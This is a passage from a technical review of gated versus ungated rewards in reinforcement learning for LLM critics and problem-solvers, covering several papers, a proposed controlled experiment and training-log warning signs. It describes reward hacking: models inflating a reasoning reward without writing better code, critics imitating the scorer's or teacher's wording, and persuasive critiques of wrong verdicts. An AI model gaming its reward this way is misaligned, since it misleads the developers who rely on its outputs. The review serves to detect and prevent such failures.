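The final accuracies are somewhat noisy too. Xiao and colleagues continued training the generator on the critic's training data, without a critic, and tested the resulting model twice on each set of questions. On HotpotQA, its accuracy was 49.6% in one run and 51.4% in the other, a difference almost as large as the critic's gain there. The average, 50.5%, is practically the same as the 50.6% reached with the critic. On Natural Questions, where the extra training gave only 51.7%, the critic has a clear advantage.

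### Why these results don't measure the gate

Xiao and colleagues never trained a critic with the diagnostic reward but without the gate. Their second stage adds the diagnostic reward, the gate and more training all at once, so its gains of 1.8 points on HotpotQA and 4.2 points on Natural Questions could come from any of these. An ungated reward might have done just as well, particularly because the word-matching scorer would seldom give a false alarm a high score.

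There is also no run in which the generator revises its answers without a critique. The refinement prompt includes an instruction to solve the question afresh, so part of the gain may come from a second attempt. The poor results with the untrained critic show that bad feedback hurts, but they don't measure how much good feedback adds beyond a second attempt.

Xiao and colleagues compared the critic's verdicts and error locations with the references, but they reported no test of whether its reasons were true. During training, they scored the reasons only by their word overlap with the teacher's text. The critic may therefore have learned to explain errors better, or only to imitate its teacher's wording.

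### Gated rewards for models that solve problems

The most direct comparisons of gated and ungated rewards come from models that solve problems. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reason in writing and then produce a program. The model earned 1 point for a valid format, 1 point if the program passed every test, and up to 1 point for the quality of its reasoning, which a separate reward model scored. A gate added the reasoning points only if the program passed every test.

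To train this scorer, Fan and colleagues had a larger model write reasoning for programming problems, then produce an improved version and a deliberately flawed one. The scorer was trained to prefer the better of two versions. On 219 hand-checked pairs, it was correct 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scorer was therefore weak, and using its scores as rewards without a gate was risky.

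Fan and colleagues compared three ways of paying the reasoning reward over 500 training steps:

| Version | Reasoning reward |
|---|---|
| Gate | Paid in full if the program passes every test, otherwise zero |
| Soft gate | Multiplied by the share of tests passed |
| Sum | Always paid in full |

The gate did best on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and the sum did worst. The paper plots these results as curves but doesn't give final scores for the two alternatives. Under the sum, the reasoning reward rose to nearly its maximum within 50 steps while the model's programming stagnated. The model had evidently learned to raise that reward in a way unrelated to writing working code. Under the gate, the reasoning reward grew slowly and stayed moderate, and the programs kept improving.

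After a full run of 1,600 steps, the gated model averaged 58.5% on a wider set of programming benchmarks, compared with 54.9% for a model rewarded only for format and passing tests. This supports adding a gated reasoning reward, but it doesn't show whether the gate itself helps, because neither model was trained with an ungated reasoning reward.

One of their preliminary measurements seemed to be evidence against a gate. They had GPT-4o-mini assess the reasoning behind 33,146 programs written by a 32-billion-parameter model, and it judged the reasoning flawless for 38% of the programs that passed their tests and 34% of those that failed. If the trained model's failures were similar, the gate improved results even though it withheld reward from a good deal of sound reasoning. This is probably because a scorer's accuracy before training matters less than what happens once a model starts optimising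 against it.

Two other papers report the same ordering. Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H²R*, trained a model on mathematical problems with a reward for the answer and a bonus for the quality of the reasoning, which a language model rated from 1 to 5. The model scored 45.65% with a gate on the bonus, 41.30% with a soft gate and 39.13% with no gate. Only 46 of the 151 problems were left for testing, so these scores amount to about 21, 19 and 18 problems solved, a difference of one to three problems. A more useful finding is that, without a gate, 34.2% of wrong answers received a reasoning score of at least 3.

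*LongTraceRL* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about long texts, with an extra reward for meeting the points of a rubric. Removing the gate, so that wrong answers could also receive the rubric reward, lowered the average score from 59.0 to 57.1. It also lowered the rubric score and the rate of correct answers during training. The total reward still ended up higher because wrong answers now received some reward, so choosing a version by total reward alone would have meant choosing the worse one.

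### A practitioner's account of a collapse

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) gives the most detailed account of an ungated reward going wrong. Verma trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching. The reward was a weighted sum of the answer's F1 score, a term rewarding answers supported by the retrieved text, and penalties for excessive searching, repeated queries and malformed tool calls.

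At step 500, the model's accuracy on held-out questions was about 26.8%. By step 1,000, it had dropped to about 19.9%, although the training score had risen to about 0.50. Around step 1,302, training collapsed and the outputs became too long. Verma suspected that the length limit was the cause and doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

Verma then multiplied the four other terms by a gate that depends on the F1 score:

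$$g(F_1) = F_1 \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-F_1}}$$

The gate is 0 for an entirely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. A smooth gate gives partly correct answers partial credit, which helps when fully correct ones are rare. This is a better argument for it than Verma's, which is that it keeps the reward differentiable, because GRPO never differentiates the reward. The gate also applies to the penalties, so wasteful searching doesn't lower the reward for a completely wrong answer. The auxiliary penalties in CRITIC-R1 have the same weakness.

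The story vividly illustrates reward hacking, but it is weaker evidence for the gate than it first appears. When Verma later removed the gate from an improved version of the agent, training didn't collapse, though the agent did worse and declined over time. Verma concludes that gating improves the quality of training but isn't needed to prevent collapse. Something else in the improved version must therefore have helped prevent it.

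The measurements are also unreliable, as Verma acknowledges. Two evaluations of the best agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma does not resolve the discrepancy. That 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall in accuracy before the collapse. Verma describes the book as a record of one person's projects on a small budget. I would trust its account of what a failing run looks like more than any of its comparisons between rewards.

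### How far these results apply to critics

All four sources report effects in the same direction, and the ungated reward fails because of the same kind of reward hacking that people worry about in critics. But critics differ from these models in important ways.

A gate may improve a critic's verdicts less than it improves a solver's answers. A solver reasons before it answers, so better reasoning can lead directly to a better answer. In the format that Xiao and colleagues use, the critic writes its verdict before its reason, so a better reason can't improve that verdict. Training on reasons might still improve later verdicts, because the same weights produce both.

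Another difference is that a critic can guess a correct verdict far more easily than a model can guess a working program. But sound explanations of wrong verdicts seem to be rare on questions with a definite answer, so a critic's gate should withhold deserved reward less often than the gate in *ReCode* did.

The scorers differ too. Fan and colleagues used a neural scorer, and a false explanation can probably get a high score from it more easily than from CRITIC-R1's word-matching. The results for solvers therefore apply better to critics with a language-model scorer than to CRITIC-R1.

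### The nearest tests on critics

The comparison described earlier from *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* is the only critic experiment covered here that changes the gate and nothing else. The gate added about 0.6 points. Among other papers on critics, *ReCrit* tests its rewards for the four outcomes of a revision, Xi and colleagues test their training stages and verdict terms, and *RefCritic* (2025) tests a reward for successful refinement.

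*RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this test. Its critic compares two answers by listing their differences and marking which ones matter, turning those into criteria, judging both answers on each criterion, and then giving a verdict. A second model scores the explanation by matching the critic's claims to items in a reference list. Each claim can match only one item, and the scorer ignores any claims beyond the number of items in the list, so neither vague claims nor long lists of claims should raise the score.

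The same 8-billion-parameter critic was trained separately with each of three rewards. The last two columns come from a test based on HelpSteer3. "Evidence found" is the share of the reference reasons that the critic identified, and "unsupported" is the share of correct verdicts whose explanations didn't match the reference evidence.

| Reward | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Evidence found | Unsupported |
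|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 84.2% | 73.5% | 68.3% | 10.8% |
| Verdict only | 85.4% | 71.8% | 54.1% | 22.5% |
| Sum of verdict and explanation | 85.1% | 74.0% | 71.4% | 9.8% |
| Product of verdict and explanation | 86.1% | 76.1% | 79.6% | 4.6% |

Rewarding only the verdict made the explanations much worse, while the verdicts improved slightly on one benchmark and got worse on the other. Adding the explanation reward to the verdict reward reversed the damage to the explanations, and multiplying the two rewards gave the best results on every measure.

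Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results from adding the verdict and explanation rewards, rather than multiplying them, to the sum's reward for plausible comments under a wrong verdict. They may be right, but multiplying also removes the reward for a right verdict with a bad explanation, which a gate would keep. The comparison doesn't include a gated critic, so we can't tell which change produced the gain.

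The scores for evidence also resemble what the critic trained on, and models from the same Qwen family wrote the references for both training and testing. RewardBench and RM-Bench are more independent because they check only the verdict. The product beats the sum by 1.0 points on RewardBench and 2.1 on RM-Bench, but the paper doesn't report repeated training runs to show whether differences of that size are reliable.

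### A direct test

A direct test would be to train critics that differ only in how their explanations are rewarded. In the table, $v$ and $d$ are the verdict and explanation scores used earlier, except that $d$ can now take any value from 0 to 1.

| Version | Reward | Comparison it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | $v$ | Whether rewarding explanations helps at all |
| Ungated | $v + d$ | Whether the gate adds anything, against the gated version |
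| Gated | $v(1 + d)$ | Whether a right verdict should earn reward by itself, against the conjunctive version |
| Conjunctive | $vd$ | Whether requiring both at once is better or merely slows learning |

All the critics should start from the same checkpoint, see the same answers in the same order and train for the same number of steps. In every version, penalties for empty or malformed critiques should apply whether or not the verdict is correct. The verdict reward is simply 1 or 0 because the payoffs that Xiao and colleagues chose would make it hard to separate the effect of the gate from the effect of discouraging false alarms.

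A gate also reduces the total amount of diagnostic reward, which might help for reasons unrelated to wrong verdicts. A fifth version could test this by giving the diagnostic reward at random, as often as the gate would. If it did as well as the gated version, the benefit would come from the smaller reward.

The experiment should use two scorers, one that compares the explanation with a reference and one that only judges whether it is convincing. If the argument for the gate is right, the gate should help a little with the reference and more without it. If the gate made no difference even without a reference, the case for it would be much weaker.

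How many training runs does this take? Verma gives the standard formula for the number of runs per version:

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their random seed, and $\Delta$ is the difference the test should detect. The formula gives the number of runs per version needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If $\sigma$ is 1 point, detecting a 2-point difference takes 4 runs per version, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 16. If $\sigma$ is 5 points, as in Verma's experiments, detecting even a 5-point difference takes 16.

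The four main versions and two scorers make seven conditions, because the verdict-only critic needs no scorer, and four runs of each make 28 critics. If each critic takes as much compute as CRITIC-R1, the whole test would take about 5,600 to 7,000 GPU hours, which a well-funded university group could afford.

#### Measuring the results

It would be better to compare these critics' recall at the same false-alarm rate than their overall verdict accuracy, which may differ only because one critic objects less often. Researchers can read the probability that each critic assigns to INCORRECT, set each critic's cut-off so that it flags 5% of right answers, and count how many wrong answers it catches. Human reviewers should check the labels for the test answers, because otherwise the test would reward agreement with the teacher.

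People should also judge the explanations, without knowing which critic wrote them. They would check each claimed error against the sources and decide whether it is real and whether it justifies the verdict. A scorer from a different model family could judge a larger sample, as long as it played no part in training.

A critic that objects only to obvious errors will seem to give better explanations, because those errors are easier to explain. Researchers can avoid this bias when comparing critics by giving each one the same answers with the correct verdicts already filled in and having it complete the critiques. This is possible because the verdict comes first in Xiao and colleagues' format.

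The most telling test would be to show critiques that reject right answers or accept wrong ones to people who don't have the answer key, and count how often the critiques persuade them, much as Wen and colleagues did with generators. An ungated reward should make these critiques more persuasive over the course of training, while a gated reward shouldn't, or should do so less. The gate is supposed to prevent this increase, but none of the critic experiments above measured it. An ordinary benchmark would also miss it if verdict accuracy stayed the same.

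Finally, the generator should revise its answers under four conditions: with the full critique, with the verdict alone, with a critique of some other answer, and with no critique. The difference in quality between revisions made with the full critique and those made with the verdict alone measures how much the diagnosis helps. If that difference is close to zero for every critic, a developer could drop both the diagnostic reward and the gate, unless people also read the critiques.

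### What to watch during training

A developer who is already training a gated critic can't wait for such a test to finish, but can find most of the likely failures in the training logs.

| Pattern in the logs | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Recall and false alarms both fall towards zero | The critic is learning to pass everything |
| Recall and false alarms rise together | The critic objects too readily, perhaps because objections earn more diagnostic reward |
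| UNSURE disappears | The payoffs never make it worthwhile |
| UNSURE spreads to easy answers | Abstaining pays too well |
| The gate stays closed for whole groups | The critic gets no training on how to explain those answers |
| Explanation scores rise equally under right and wrong verdicts | The critic is learning what the scorer likes |
| Explanation scores rise but human ratings don't | The critic is exploiting the scorer or copying the teacher's wording |

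The developer should track how often the gate opens separately for right and wrong answers, because the overall rate is not very informative. At the average answer accuracy in Xiao and colleagues' tests, a critic that passed every answer would open the gate about 58% of the time, compared with about 63% for their trained critic and 64% for the untrained one. If the rate climbs towards 100% for right answers while sinking for wrong ones, the critic is giving up on finding errors.

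The developer can also usefully count the groups in which no critique passes the gate. Some are inevitable at first, but if their number stays high, the answers are too hard for the critic, and the developer could add easier ones or return to training the verdict. Chen and colleagues avoided much of the problem by using only comparisons that their critic judged correctly in 2 to 6 of 8 attempts, so most groups should contain both right and wrong verdicts.

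The developer should compute and log explanation scores under wrong verdicts, which are easy to overlook because the gate gives them no reward. In a healthy run, explanations under right verdicts increasingly outscore those under wrong verdicts. If both sets of scores rise together, the critic is probably learning a style that raises its score whether or not the content is true. The gate doesn't prevent this, since a style learned under right verdicts will carry over to wrong ones. A very fast rise is also suspicious, as in *ReCode*, where the ungated reasoning reward was nearly at its maximum after 50 steps.

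Another easy check is to count the claims in each critique. When Chen and colleagues let every claim count towards the score, their critic went from listing 3.3 differences per comparison to 8.1, and its verdicts got slightly worse.

These checks need a large, fixed set of answers with trustworthy labels. A false-alarm rate of 5% measured on 500 right answers has a margin of error of about 2 points, and a recall of 18% measured on 500 wrong answers has a margin of about 3 points. Verma chose between versions of the search agent using about 36 questions per dataset, which gives a margin of about 16 points. Some rankings changed when the sets grew to 500 questions.

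In Verma's runs, the training score lagged behind the model's actual ability by roughly 50 to 100 steps, so a short plateau is no reason to stop. But if the reward rises while accuracy on the fixed set falls, the developer should stop the run and read some of the highest-scoring critiques, starting with those whose verdicts are wrong.
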